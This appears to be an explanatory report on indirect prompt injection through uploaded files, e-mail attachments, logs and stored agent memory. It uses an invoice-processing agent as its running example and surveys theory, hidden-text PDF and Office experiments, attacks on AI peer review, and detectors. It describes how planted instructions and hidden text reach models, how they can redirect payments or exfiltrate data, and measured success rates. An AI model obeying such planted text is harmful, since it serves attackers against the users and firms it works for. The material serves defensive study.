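# Prompt injection through uploaded files, logs and attachments in AI agents that summarise and store

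## What happens when an agent reads a file

Prompt injection is an attack on software built around a language model, in which an attacker gets the model to read text that changes what the software does. The attacker can put this text in a document, an email attachment or a log file. They then need no access to the victim's computer or accounts, because the victim, or a program working for the victim, gives the file to the model. Companies let such software read files unattended, act on their contents and keep notes for later, so the attacker's text can affect both the software's actions and the notes it keeps.

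A language model takes text and computes a plausible continuation, one word fragment (or token) at a time. Developers train chatbot models further so that the continuation reads like the reply of an assistant carrying out the instructions in the text. A model by itself only produces output such as text, and it affects the world through tools, which are ordinary software such as a mail program or a file store. The surrounding program runs a tool whenever the model's output contains a request in an agreed format. An agent is a language model that can call tools to carry out a task. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) also requires an agent to keep state over several turns and to plan sequences of actions. However, a model with a single mail tool and little or no planning can be enough for an attacker.

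The context is all the text a model receives at one moment. The Decoder's *Anthropic claims context engineering beats prompt engineering when managing AI agents* lists its usual parts as system instructions (the developer's standing orders), tools, external data and the message history. A model retains nothing between requests, so the surrounding program has to put anything the agent appears to remember back into the context. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) describes how tool results, the model's own reasoning and the user's messages build up during long tasks until they reach the context limit. It compares three remedies: clearing old tool results, compressing the history, and moving notes into a memory outside the context. An agent with such a memory can carry text from one task into another.

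### The path of an invoice

Suppose a firm buys its office furniture from one supplier, which e-mails an invoice to the accounts department each month as a PDF attachment. A clerk has set up an agent that can read and send mail, save files to shared folders and keep notes. The clerk has asked it to summarise each invoice, file it in the supplier's folder and remember the bank account and payment terms for when the bill is due.

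When the invoice arrives, a mailbox rule starts the agent before anyone has opened the PDF. The file is a set of instructions for drawing pages, so other software has to convert it into something the model can take in. This step is called text extraction, even though it can also produce images. According to Anthropic's *PDF support*, the company's system converts each PDF page into an image, extracts its text, and gives both to its Claude models. OpenAI's *File inputs* describes the same treatment for PDFs, but from Word files and presentations the system takes only the text and drops embedded pictures and charts. From spreadsheets, it takes up to the first 1,000 rows of each sheet and adds a model-generated summary. Depending on the file format, the model may therefore receive a rather different document from the one the clerk would open. The model's version can include text that a person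 looking at the page would never see.

The surrounding program then assembles the context. A one-page invoice fits in whole, but long files have to be cut. OpenAI's *Optimizing File Uploads in ChatGPT Enterprise* describes one way of doing this, which the company warns may change. The system pastes up to 110,000 tokens of uploaded text into the context. If a single document is longer than that, the system pastes in the beginning and puts the rest in a private search index, from which it retrieves passages that seem relevant to a question. If several documents together exceed the limit, it divides 55,000 tokens evenly among them, then divides another 55,000 in proportion to how much of each document remains. A sentence on page 400 of a report may therefore never reach the model, or may reach it only when someone asks a related question.

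For the invoice, the context holds the developer's instructions, the clerk's request and the supplier's text. Chu describes the intended order of trust as developer first, then operator (the organisation that deploys the agent), then user, and last the environment, which covers everything the agent reads from outside. In practice, Chu writes, tool outputs typically go back into the context with no explicit mark of how far to trust them, and most agents implicitly treat them as highly trusted. Chu calls this "principal trust inversion" and traces every tool-layer attack found in the survey of 116 papers to it. One person sorted those papers and no second reader checked the sorting, but the mechanism is easy to see in the invoice case, where the supplier's words sit in the same text as the clerk's and the model has only limited means of telling them apart.

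The model then generates a continuation of the whole context, usually containing a short summary and a request to save the file. The surrounding program saves the file, adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This loop repeats until the model's output contains no further request. The supplier's text normally stays in the context throughout, so it can influence later tool calls as well as the first.

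By the end, the agent has acted, stored something, or both. In this example, it has put a PDF in a folder and written a note with the supplier's name, account number and payment terms. Rewriting a session or document into a short note for later tasks is called memory consolidation. Unless the developer has built in a record of sources, the note doesn't show whether the account number came from the clerk or from an attachment that anyone could have sent.

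### Direct and indirect injection

In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the user, who types instructions into the model's input to make the application do something its developer ruled out, such as revealing its hidden instructions. Researchers had shown this on GPT-3 and applications built on it before anyone had studied attacks in which the user is innocent.

Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, described that second case and named it indirect prompt injection, in which the attacker places instructions in material that the model will later read while working for somebody else. They pointed out that an application which fetches documents blurs the line between data and instructions, and compared processing untrusted text to running a stranger's code. The routes they listed include web pages returned by a search, personal files that an application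 retrieves, and e-mails that an assistant processes automatically. They also demonstrated attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat, on code-completion engines and on test applications of their own. These demonstrations showed that such attacks could work on the systems of early 2023, but did not measure how often they succeeded.

In the rest of this report, "planted instruction" means the attacker's text, and "carrier" means the file, attachment or log entry that brings it to the agent.

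Every document is supposed to influence the agent that reads it, so a definition of prompt injection needs to specify which influence counts as an attack. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines it as embedded instructions influencing the agent beyond the authority granted to the content that holds them. A supplier is entitled to state the amount due on an invoice, but not to decide who receives copies of the clerk's mail. Bank details are harder to classify, since a firm would expect to find them on an invoice. A forged invoice with a false account number could also mislead a human clerk, and it is not injection because the number is only false data. Injection begins when the text also directs the agent's conduct, for instance by steering it away from comparing the new number with the old one. Both frauds can have the same result, and a defence that removes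 every instruction from a file would still let the false number through.

### Neighbouring attacks

Training data poisoning happens earlier, when an attacker corrupts the material from which a model learns. The effect is stored in the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) and may reach everyone who uses that model. A planted instruction does not change the weights and works only while it is in the context, unless the agent writes it down. The terms are easy to confuse because Chu and others use "memory poisoning" for corrupting an agent's stored notes, which involves no training.

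Jailbreaking means getting a model to drop its safety rules, and the person doing it is usually the user. An older guide, OWASP's *LLM01*, treated direct injection and jailbreaking as the same thing. IBM's *What is a prompt injection attack?* notes that people often use "prompt injection" and "jailbreaking" interchangeably but that the techniques differ. The difference matters for files because a model that refuses every dangerous request may still follow a stranger's instruction in a file to forward an e-mail, since forwarding an e-mail breaks no safety rule.

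Prompt injection most resembles macro malware from the victim's side, because both arrive in an office document. A macro is a small program inside the file that the word processor or spreadsheet runs. Administrators can switch macros off, and scanners can look for the code. Switching off macros does not stop a planted instruction, which may be plain prose in a file with no executable part. The instruction is harmless to a person who opens the file and takes effect only when a model reads it.

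The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit foundation, ranks prompt injection first in its 2026 Top 10 risks for language-model applications and lists data and model poisoning separately, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. In its companion list for agents, OWASP (2025) places hidden prompts under "Agent Goal Hijack".

Prompt injection's first place in the OWASP LLM Top 10 reflects practitioners' judgement more than recorded incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), from a security vendor, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases for the 2026 edition, but gave them a quarter of the weight and a community vote three-quarters. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that prompt injection would have missed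 the top ten on incident counts alone. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so fewer clean exploits reach public databases. That may be right, but the count can't confirm it, because it would also be low if attackers seldom tried or victims seldom noticed.

### Who can write to the carrier

When someone uploads a file, they choose what the agent reads. This offers some protection, but they often did not write the file and may want a summary because they have not read it. Some uploads come straight from outsiders. In an example from OWASP's older guide, a job applicant uploads a résumé with a planted instruction, and an employee later asks a model to summarise it.

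An attachment can reach an agent without the recipient choosing it. Anyone who knows the accounts department's address can get a PDF to the clerk's agent, whenever they like and as often as the mail system allows. Greshake and colleagues therefore classed e-mail as an "active" route, in contrast to planting text on a web page and waiting for a search to retrieve it. A familiar sender's name is little assurance that an attachment is safe, since the sender may have forwarded someone else's document or lost control of the mailbox.

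Logs can also carry text from outsiders, even though outsiders have no permission to edit them. A log is a program's running record of its own events, but many of its fields copy what an outsider typed, such as the user name in a failed login, the address a visitor requested or the subject line of an incoming message. When the supplier's invoice reaches the firm, the mail server may log the sender and the subject, which include words the supplier chose. An agent that summarises the night's errors for the technical staff may read that entry the next morning. The log file's permissions don't show that the supplier chose those words, because they record who may write to the file, not where each field came from.

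### What can go wrong

The simplest harm is a false summary. The agent tells the clerk the wrong invoice amount, or leaves out a new late-payment charge, and the clerk relies on it. This can happen without any faulty tool call, so taking away the agent's tools doesn't prevent it. A summary can also do harm when every statement in it is true. Wang and colleagues tested an assistant running on GPT-5 that advised users simulated by language models, with a seller who controlled only the content attached to its own product. Instructions planted in that content raised the share of cases in which the user chose the product by an average of 77.4, 47.0 and 33.7 percentage points in three test environments, although the facts about the products stayed the same. Real buyers may be harder to persuade than simulated ones, but the test shows that an accurate recommendation can still serve the seller instead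 of the user.

An unauthorised action goes further, because the agent uses a tool for the attacker's purpose. The clerk's agent might forward other suppliers' invoices to an outside address. This is exfiltration, which means sending private data to a place the attacker can read. Greshake and colleagues foresaw this for assistants that read mail, have access to personal data and can send messages. In another of OWASP's scenarios, a user asks for a summary of a web page and the agent deletes the user's e-mails. Ordinary access controls may not detect the forwarding of the invoices, since the clerk gave the agent permission to send mail.

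A stored note can cause harm long after the invoice has left the context. Suppose the agent's note records a false account number, or a standing rule that the attacker wrote. Weeks later, the clerk asks the agent to pay the furniture supplier, the surrounding program puts the note back into the context, and the agent misdirects the payment in a session that contains no suspicious file. In 2023, Greshake and colleagues mentioned injections copied into memory, and Invicti reports that OWASP's 2026 entry on prompt injection now covers them. Chu explains that these attacks are hard to catch because they look like a normal write to memory in one session and a normal read in another, and neither session contains evidence of both. Chu's survey, which runs to April 2026, found no benchmark that tests for this delayed harm.

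## The theory: why text in a file can act as an instruction

The clerk's request and the supplier's invoice reach the model as a single sequence of tokens. The surrounding program usually puts markers between them, but the markers are also tokens, and the model processes them like the rest. It first looks up a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each token. In the standard design, the word "send" gets the same embedding whether the clerk or the supplier wrote it. Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, compared developers' instructions with 50,000 user messages. Depending on how the model splits text into tokens, 61.5 to 82.3 per cent of the distinct tokens in the instructions also occurred in the messages.

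Later layers of the model combine each token's numbers with those of earlier tokens, so the model can infer much about where a passage came from. But nothing enforces that inference, and the attacker controls some of the evidence for it. Simon Willison, the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection" in 2022, describes research by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell in which models gave more weight to a passage's style than to the markers around it.

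In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 blog post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argued that a model makes no inherent distinction between data and instructions because it only predicts the next token. On this view, developers who train a model to favour instructions, or who mark which text is data, are adding a distinction that the underlying technology lacks.

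Wang and colleagues use a simple notation for prompt injection. The user sets a task, G<sub>u</sub>. While working on it, the agent reads external content, X<sub>e</sub>, and the attacker controls part of that content, M<sub>a</sub>. M<sub>a</sub> may be one line of an invoice or one field of a log. An injection succeeds when M<sub>a</sub> changes the agent's behaviour as though its writer had the authority to give instructions, which they call an "authority mismatch". They also distinguish how the text gets in from what it does. The same PDF could cause a leak, a false payment or a slanted summary.

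### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program tricked by someone with fewer privileges into using its authority on their behalf. If a planted instruction leads the agent to forward mail that the supplier could not read, the request carries the clerk's valid credentials. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) warns that a valid credential does not by itself establish which actions are authorised, and that security teams must verify whom an agent is acting for.

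In ordinary software, engineers can often fix a confused deputy by making it check each request against the permissions of whoever made it. This is difficult with an agent, because its request to send mail comes from a context containing text from both the clerk and the supplier, and the request does not record whose words prompted it. David C therefore calls language models "inherently confusable".

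### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

SQL is the language that programs use to query databases. Suppose the accounts department has a search box for supplier names, and the program behind it pastes whatever a visitor types straight into an SQL command. A visitor can then type punctuation that ends the name, followed by a command of their own, and the database will run it.

Parameterised queries prevent this. The program sends the database a command with a blank in it, and sends the visitor's text separately. The database works out the structure of the command before it fills the blank, so the text can only serve as a value, such as a name to look up. David C dates the peak of SQL injection to around 2010 and writes that a decade of breaches then led to better defaults, which have made it rare in websites.

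The fix works because SQL separates commands from values, and the database can handle a value without interpreting it. An agent has to interpret the invoice to summarise it, so the invoice's text must be able to affect the model's output. A developer can put the file in a separate field of the request, but the text still enters the computation that produces the next tool call.

Users want agents to follow some instructions in files, such as a request to quote a reference number with the payment. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, argue from such cases that separating data from instructions is the wrong goal. In their example, the sender of an email asks for a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. The right response depends on whether the approval is genuine, and a defence that stopped the email from influencing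 the agent would block real approvals too.

David C concludes that developers should reduce the likelihood and impact of injection instead of expecting a cure, and should rely mainly on safeguards outside the model. The post recommends lowering an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing, a safeguard from a discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. Once the invoice agent had opened the PDF, it could do only what the supplier could do, which is little more than email the firm.

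### When an injection can do serious harm

Willison's "lethal trifecta" is the combination of three conditions that allows data theft: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. In July 2026 he applied it to Anthropic's Claude chat, which keeps memories of past conversations and can fetch web pages. A page may contain a planted instruction, and the address of the next page Claude requests can carry private data to whoever runs that site. Anthropic had restricted which addresses the tool could visit, but it allowed links found on pages the tool had already fetched. The researcher Ayush Paul used such links to extract a user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic has since stopped the tool from following them.

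Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) turns a similar list into a design rule. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrustworthy input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change state or communicate externally.

An agent that needs all three should work under supervision, such as human approval of its actions. Meta's example, an email assistant, could comply by reading only mail from trusted senders, by having no access to sensitive data, or by sending new mail only to trusted recipients or after a person has checked the draft. The rule also covers harms outside the trifecta, such as a payment to the wrong account, which can be serious even if no data leaves the firm. The clerk's invoice agent has all three properties, so under the rule it should not run unattended.

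If the firm removes the agent's tools and memory, the remaining program only reads a file and displays a summary. This program complies with the Rule of Two and usually lacks a way to send data out, which the trifecta requires. However, if the display loads images from web addresses in the summary, those requests can carry data. A planted instruction can also still falsify the summary. Meta says that its rule does not cover misinformation in an agent's response, which it counts among the "lower consequence" outcomes. The severity depends on what the reader does with the summary. For example, a clerk might rely on a false summary to make a payment that the agent could not make itself.

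Stored notes create another gap in the rule, which applies to each session separately. An agent may write a note about the invoice in one session and make a payment based on that note in a later one. Each session appears to have only two of the properties, unless the developer continues to treat the note as untrustworthy input.

### Can training create a dependable boundary?

A defence based on training can work without a boundary as strict as the one in SQL, but the model must distinguish the clerk's instructions from the supplier's so reliably that attackers cannot find an exception. *ResumeShield* (2026), a paper on injection in CV screening, lists several training approaches. Developers can reserve special tokens to mark the instruction channel and train the model to follow only that channel, reward it for ignoring injected instructions, or teach it to rank sources by privilege.

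Some test results support them. Willison reports that none of 720 attacks succeeded against recent Claude models in a test commissioned by Anthropic, and that 6,000 attempts by email failed to extract a secret from an assistant running on an older Claude model. An Anthropic employee wrote that the company should have called its account of the first test "defeating the lethal trifecta". However, the models in that test ran in a mode that also uses a classifier to block actions, so the result cannot be credited to training alone. Willison accepts that training has made attacks much harder, but he still advises against deploying an agent where an injection could cause irreversible damage, because a more sophisticated attacker could succeed where thousands of attempts have failed.

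Part of the disagreement is about what "dependable" means. A small failure rate may be acceptable for an agent that sorts newsletters but not for one that reads the accounts department's email, since anyone can easily email that department many times. If each attempt had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one of a thousand attempts would succeed is about 63 per cent. Real attackers can also learn from their failures.

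A change of architecture might make it easier to train a model to distinguish data from instructions. *ASIDE* (2025) describes a model that rotates the embeddings of data tokens, so that "send" is represented by different numbers in an invoice than in a request. If the surrounding program has labelled the file as data, an attacker cannot remove this difference by changing the file's text. The model still has to learn how to treat the two kinds of token.

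### Proofs and their assumptions

Pant and colleagues set out to prove that, in the standard design, no amount of training can guarantee that a model's decisions to refuse, call a tool or write to memory depend on what untrusted text means and not on how someone has encoded it. Their argument begins with the problem of telling where text came from. If trusted and untrusted text are equally likely, the lowest possible error rate in guessing the origin of an internal representation is ½(1 − TV), where TV measures how far the two sets of representations differ, from 0 when they are identically distributed to 1 when they do not overlap. Any overlap therefore makes some error unavoidable. Untrusted text is also an input to the computation that produces the decisions, and training covers only finitely many of the endless ways to encode the same meaning.

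The theorem assumes shared embeddings, no unforgeable record of origin, and decisions made inside the shared computation. It does not apply if a separate program authorises tool calls. The overlap is obvious for single tokens but is an assumption for the representations in later layers, which the paper supports with measurements on one small model. The last step shows that training cannot certify the model's behaviour on unseen encodings, but it does not show that the model will misbehave on one. The required property also differs from resistance to injection, because a model that followed a planted instruction in every encoding would satisfy it.

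*The Defense Trilemma* (Bhatt, Munshi and colleagues, 2026) studies a wrapper that rewrites prompts before they reach the model. Each prompt has a danger score, and it is safe if the score is below a threshold. The ideal wrapper would leave safe prompts unchanged, give similar prompts similar rewrites, and bring every score below the threshold. The paper proves that no wrapper can do all three if prompts can change gradually from safe to unsafe. A wrapper that leaves every safe prompt unchanged and makes no sudden jumps must also leave some prompt exactly at the threshold unchanged, and that prompt is unsafe.

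The proof assistant Lean has verified this proof, but its result has limited practical reach. A prompt at the threshold is only borderline, and the paper needs a further condition on how steeply danger rises nearby to show that clearly unsafe prompts get through. The theorem also does not apply to filters that reject some files, because rejection makes the kind of jump that the theorem excludes. Bhatt and colleagues say their result does not rule out training, changes of architecture or human review. For filters that reject prompts, *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves, under a cryptographic assumption, that every filter that runs much faster than the model it protects will fail for some specially constructed models.

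Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's theorem holds however the model works. Suppose an agent receives a notice that a supplier has changed banks. The notice is genuine in one case and forged by a fraudster in another, but the agent observes exactly the same thing in both. If it updates the account with probability p, it makes the wrong choice with probability p in the forged case and 1 − p in the genuine one. The two error rates add up to 1, so at least one of them is 50 per cent or more. This result depends on the assumption that the cases look identical, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian say they have not proved that such pairs exist in every deployment. A call to the supplier's known telephone number, for example, could tell the two cases apart. In their experiments, the most common successful tactic was to forge an earlier message from the user, which an agent might have caught by checking the user's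 sent mail.

A more encouraging result relies on enforcement outside the model. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) compares an agent with a reference agent that runs the same plan under the same monitor but never follows untrusted content. The agent is secure in this relative sense if an injection never lets the attacker distinguish between two values of the user's secret data that the attacker couldn't also distinguish through the reference agent.

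In one example, an agent looks up an account number, reads an email and displays a summary. Its plan never uses the web, but it has a web-fetching tool, and an instruction planted in the email can use that tool to send out the number. In the repaired version, the monitor withdraws the tool when the agent reads the email. Dongol used the proof assistant Isabelle to prove that an agent is secure in this sense if the monitor permanently withdraws every tool an injection could call by the time the agent first reads untrusted content. This holds regardless of which text the model treats as an instruction.

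The proof assumes that the agent fixes its plan before reading anything untrusted, that every call goes through the monitor, that each injection produces a single call on a schedule fixed in advance, and that the attacker cannot observe timing. It does not cover the clerk's agent, because that agent's model chooses each step as it goes. Dongol adds that the assumptions fail when retrieval carries memory from one session to another. The guarantee covers only leaks, not false summaries. The protection also limits what the agent can do, since an agent that loses its mail tool when it reads an email cannot reply to it.

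Firms cannot use these results to predict how often attacks will succeed. Pant and colleagues tried five kinds of injection on two small models to which their theorem applies, and both models refused all five. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian refined emails against Claude Sonnet 4.6, then tried them unchanged on other models. The emails succeeded in 63.3 per cent of cases on GPT-5.4 and 92.6 per cent on Gemini 3 Pro. The theorem predicts neither figure. The success rate depends on the model, the carrier, the agent's tools and the attacker's persistence, and researchers can estimate it only by running attacks or studying real ones.

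## Laboratory tests with documents whose hidden text only software reads

The text an agent receives from a supplier's invoice can differ from the page a clerk sees, so an attacker can hide an instruction where only the agent will read it. This attack suits laboratory tests because researchers can make two files that look identical on screen and differ only in the text that software extracts.

### Why a page and its text can differ

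A PDF stores each character as a code. To display the page, a viewer looks up the code in a font and draws the shape it finds there. To extract the text, software typically looks up the same code in a separate table of letters. Liu and Ming (2026) explain in *What Users See Is Not What Models Read* that text extraction supports searching, copying and accessibility, and that the PDF standard does not require the extracted text to match the displayed page. An attacker can therefore create a mismatch without exploiting a bug.

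The text that software extracts from Office files can also differ from what a person sees. *When File Ingestion Misleads Language Models* (Li, 2026) gives the example of an Excel cell that stores 1,000,000 but is formatted to show figures in thousands, so a person sees $1,000. Six of the seven text extractors that Li tried on such a cell returned 1,000,000.

Software may extract text that the page does not show, different letters from those displayed, or the visible words in a different order. It may also miss something a person can see, such as the footer of a Word document. A filter that looks for hidden text can't catch a reordered sentence, because all of its words are visible on the page.

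Before today's language models, *PDF Mirage* (Markwood, Shen and colleagues, 2017) demonstrated PDFs that people read one way and online services another. These PDFs subverted the systems that conferences use to assign papers to reviewers, evaded the plagiarism checker Turnitin, and placed masked content in the indexes of three search engines. The services had avoided optical character recognition (OCR), which recovers text from a picture of the page, because of the computing power it requires.

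The same PDF page can also look different in different programs. According to Imperial College London's *pdf errors* page, a 2018 study by Tomasz Kuchta and colleagues compared 11 popular readers on more than 230,000 documents and found 30 distinct bugs in the readers and files.

### How often the mismatch reaches a model

Liu and Ming made PDFs with 25 kinds of mismatch and ran them through 16 PDF programs. Ten of the programs both display pages and extract text, and none of the ten always extracted the same text it displayed. Adobe Acrobat did best, with differences between extracted and displayed text for 9 of the 25 kinds. Pdfium, an open-source library, had differences for 22.

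Liu and Ming then sent documents to seven commercial model services, using models available in March 2026, and asked for a summary or the answer to a question. They counted a service as exposed to a mismatch if the attacker's version of the facts appeared in at least one of ten answers. Each service was exposed to between 12 and 21 of the 25 kinds of mismatch. An attack worked at least once in 169 combinations of mismatch, task and service, and in 161 of those it worked at least eight times in ten. When they removed the mismatch and kept everything else the same, none of 1,260 runs produced the attacker's version.

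Whether a model received the hidden text depended mainly on the software that prepared the file, so the same model could receive it in one product and not in another. One web chat product kept hidden text from its model in short PDFs but not in long ones, possibly because it switched from page images to extracted text. A firm that tests its agent on a one-page invoice may therefore learn little about how the agent handles a long contract.

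Li tested Office files on eight chat assistants and coding agents in October 2026, with five attack scenarios and ten trials of each. An attack counted as successful only if the answer gave the attacker's version without mentioning any discrepancy. Overall, 64 per cent of attacks succeeded. They succeeded in every trial against Gemini and in 22 per cent of trials against Antigravity, Google's coding agent. For Anthropic's products, the rate was 80 per cent against the Claude chat assistant and 24 per cent against Claude Code, an agent that can choose its own tools for opening a file. The chat assistants and the agents received different requests, so file handling may not explain the whole difference.

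The files in both studies contained false or altered facts but no instructions to the model, so in the terms used earlier they are false data rather than prompt injection. The studies show that hidden content regularly reaches commercial models, but they did not test whether a model obeys hidden instructions.

### Hidden instructions in papers under AI review

The best evidence on whether models follow hidden instructions comes from studies of peer review. Many researchers now use language models to help review papers, and some authors have put hidden instructions for these models in real preprints. A review usually includes a score, so researchers can measure how much the hidden text changes it by having a model review the same paper with and without that text.

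Li, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, tested 12 models on 898 papers submitted to the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS and ICLR. They added one hidden instruction asking for a favourable review, which looked like harmless text to a human reader. Among the papers each model had originally scored below 8 out of 10, they counted how many then received a higher score. The table gives the results for five of the models.

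| Model | Released | Scores raised, NeurIPS 2022 | Scores raised, ICLR 2023 | Scores raised, ICLR 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | July 2024 | 96.4% | 91.9% | 25.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | October 2025 | 10.0% | 13.3% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | December 2025 | 74.2% | 73.3% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 13.0% | 8.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | May 2026 | 78.6% | 73.6% | 75.6% |

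The newest model was among the most vulnerable, so newer models are not always more resistant. The low figures for GPT-5.4 and Claude Haiku 4.5 may overstate the effect of the attack. Each figure compares one review of the original paper with one review of the altered paper, and some scores would probably rise on a second review even without the hidden text. Few of GPT-5.4's increases were large, and at most 4.9 per cent of its low-scored papers at any of the conferences reached a score of 8.

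Li and colleagues varied the attack on Gemini 3 Flash and found that the wording of the hidden instruction made the largest difference. Its position in the paper also mattered, but repeating it brought no consistent gain. A model that resists the standard wording might therefore not resist another.

A high score after an attack is also weak evidence that the attack worked unless the score before it is known. *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (Keuper, 2025) found that very simple hidden instructions produced acceptance rates of up to 100 per cent, but many of the models accepted more than 95 per cent of papers without them. In *Publish to Perish* (2025), researchers took a hidden instruction from real preprints, added it to two rejected papers and asked GPT-4o for five reviews of each. They could not show that the instruction had any effect, because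 GPT-4o already praised the unaltered papers.

In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) hid text meant to influence AI reviewers in 50 rejected papers and tested four review systems on them. A separate model inferred a score from each review, and the average score rose by 0.70 to 2.42 points, depending on the system. Their own system had the smallest rise, but its scores became much more scattered, with the standard deviation increasing from 1.10 to 2.88. It noticed the manipulation in 8 of the 50 papers and treated most of those cases as serious ethical violations, which presumably lowered their scores, while the hidden text strongly influenced other reviews. The system's small average rise therefore probably combines large rises with some large falls.

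Teo and colleagues attribute the eight detections partly to the fact that the model received an image of each page as well as its text. The hidden words were missing from the image. Anthropic's PDF processing also supplies both versions, so an agent reading the supplier's invoice might have the evidence it needs to notice a hidden instruction. But for the other 42 papers, the system had both versions and still did not report the manipulation.

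In a separate test, *SafeReview* (2026) found that hidden prompts raised the average rating from 5.72 to 7.33, and by 4.26 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking. Like those of Li and colleagues, these results depend on the models and prompts chosen, and they cover only scores. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (2026), a survey of AI in research and peer review, notes that a change in score without a change in the science shows the reviewing model's sensitivity but not an effect on the conference's decision, in which human reviewers and editors may also take part.

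### The quiz with a sixth problem

*The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026) describes a test with hidden text that was harder to classify than a demand for praise, which is plainly out of place in a scientific paper. Howard and his collaborators made two PDFs of an algebra quiz that looked the same on the page, with five problems and an optional challenge. The second PDF also contained text that only software could read. Some of it addressed an AI directly, asking it to identify itself and provide a cryptographic signature, and one item was a sixth algebra problem.

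They gave each PDF to Claude and to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, in a fresh session and asked for a complete worked answer sheet. Neither added a problem to the ordinary quiz. For the altered quiz, both solved the sixth problem correctly and noted that it was not on the printed page. Claude explained that it had included the problem for completeness. Codex wrote that it treated notes directed at an AI as content, not instructions. The hidden text also asked the assistants to identify themselves, but neither visibly did so, and neither complied with the signature request.

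Howard is concerned that the hidden problem enlarged the assignment. The user had asked for answers to a quiz with five visible questions, and text that the user could not see added to the work. On this view, whether to add anything was the user's decision.

However, a quiz is supposed to determine which problems the answer sheet covers, and the user asked for a complete sheet without saying how many problems there were. Hidden text in a PDF can also have a legitimate purpose, such as describing a picture to a blind reader, so an assistant has some reason not to ignore it. Both answer sheets included a note on where the extra problem came from, so the user could easily delete the answer.

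What happened is better described as a misread assignment than as an injection. Under Wang and colleagues' definition, an injection must exceed the authority granted to the content, and it is unclear whether one more algebra problem exceeds the authority of a quiz. An attacker could still exploit the same misreading. The requests that failed were addressed to an AI, while the text that worked looked like another item in the task. If the clerk asked an agent to prepare payments for every invoice in a file, a hidden extra invoice would also look like part of the task, and the agent could do real damage by correctly preparing a payment to the wrong company.

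Howard ran each assistant once on each PDF, so the test produced four answer sheets and gives no failure rate. He also did not control how either product processed the file. The test does show that an assistant can recognise hidden text, refuse its obvious commands and still let it change the task.

### Comparing the page with its text

Software can look for hidden instructions before a file reaches the model. *PhantomLint* (Murray, 2025) describes a tool that compares what a page shows with what software extracts from it. The tool first searches the extracted text for passages that resemble a short list of typical planted instructions. For each match, it makes an image of the smallest area of the page that should contain the passage and runs OCR on it. If words in the passage are missing from the OCR result, the tool reports them as hidden.

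This comparison does not depend on how the attacker hid the text. Murray tested it on 26 purpose-made PDF and HTML files covering nine ways of hiding text, and it detected the instruction in every one. It also found all the hidden instructions in 113 real documents, mostly CVs and preprints. But Murray had found most of these documents by searching the web for phrases common in hidden instructions, and the tool's own list contains similar phrases, so this result does not show how well the tool would handle unfamiliar wording.

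Murray measured false alarms on 3,257 papers accepted at ICML 2025, another machine-learning conference. PhantomLint flagged three (about 0.09 per cent), all wrongly, because OCR had misread unusual letters or very small print. The tool took an average of 68 seconds per paper on a 2021 laptop, which would be acceptable for a conference but slow for a busy mailbox.

### CrackedPDFs

Murray's test had many harmless documents but only a modest number of hidden instructions. For *CrackedPDFs*, Thienpreecha and Subramanian (2026) generated a much larger collection in which they knew exactly what each file contained. They produced 29,322 PDFs from 4,983 one-page documents, such as invoices, memos and course handouts. Of the PDFs, 9,774 contained a hidden instruction and 19,548 were harmless. The harmless files included controls matched to the altered files and based on the same original documents,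 which makes it harder for a detector to succeed just by recognising patterns the generator leaves in its files.

The researchers kept all versions of a document together when they divided the collection, so a detector could not be trained on one version of an invoice and tested on another. The test set had 2,919 files, a third of which contained hidden instructions.

The main measure was F1, which combines precision (the share of flagged files that contain an injection) and recall (the share of injected files that the detector flags). A perfect detector scores 1. On this test set, a program that flagged every file would score 0.5.

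| Detector | What it examines | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Text-only model | Word frequencies in the extracted text | 1.000, but failed the shortcut audit |
| Hybrid detector | PDF structure and cleaned text | 0.960 |
| XGBoost | PDF structure | 0.651 |
| Rule baseline | Fixed rules | 0.623 |
| Logistic regression | PDF structure | 0.502 |
| PromptGuard | Extracted text | 0.390 |

The hybrid detector missed only 2 of the 973 injected files and wrongly flagged 78 of the 1,946 harmless ones. It scored every injected file higher than its matched control, but a working filter has to apply one threshold to all files. At the threshold used, it classified 95.9 per cent of the matched files correctly. These figures imply that nearly all the false alarms were matched controls, and that the detector flagged about 8 per cent of those controls.

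Even the overall false alarm rate of 4 per cent would be a burden in an office where injections are rare. If one invoice in a thousand contained a hidden instruction, the detector would raise about 40 false alarms for each invoice that contained one. PhantomLint's much lower rate is not directly comparable, because it was measured on ordinary conference papers, which are easier to clear than files designed to resemble attacks.

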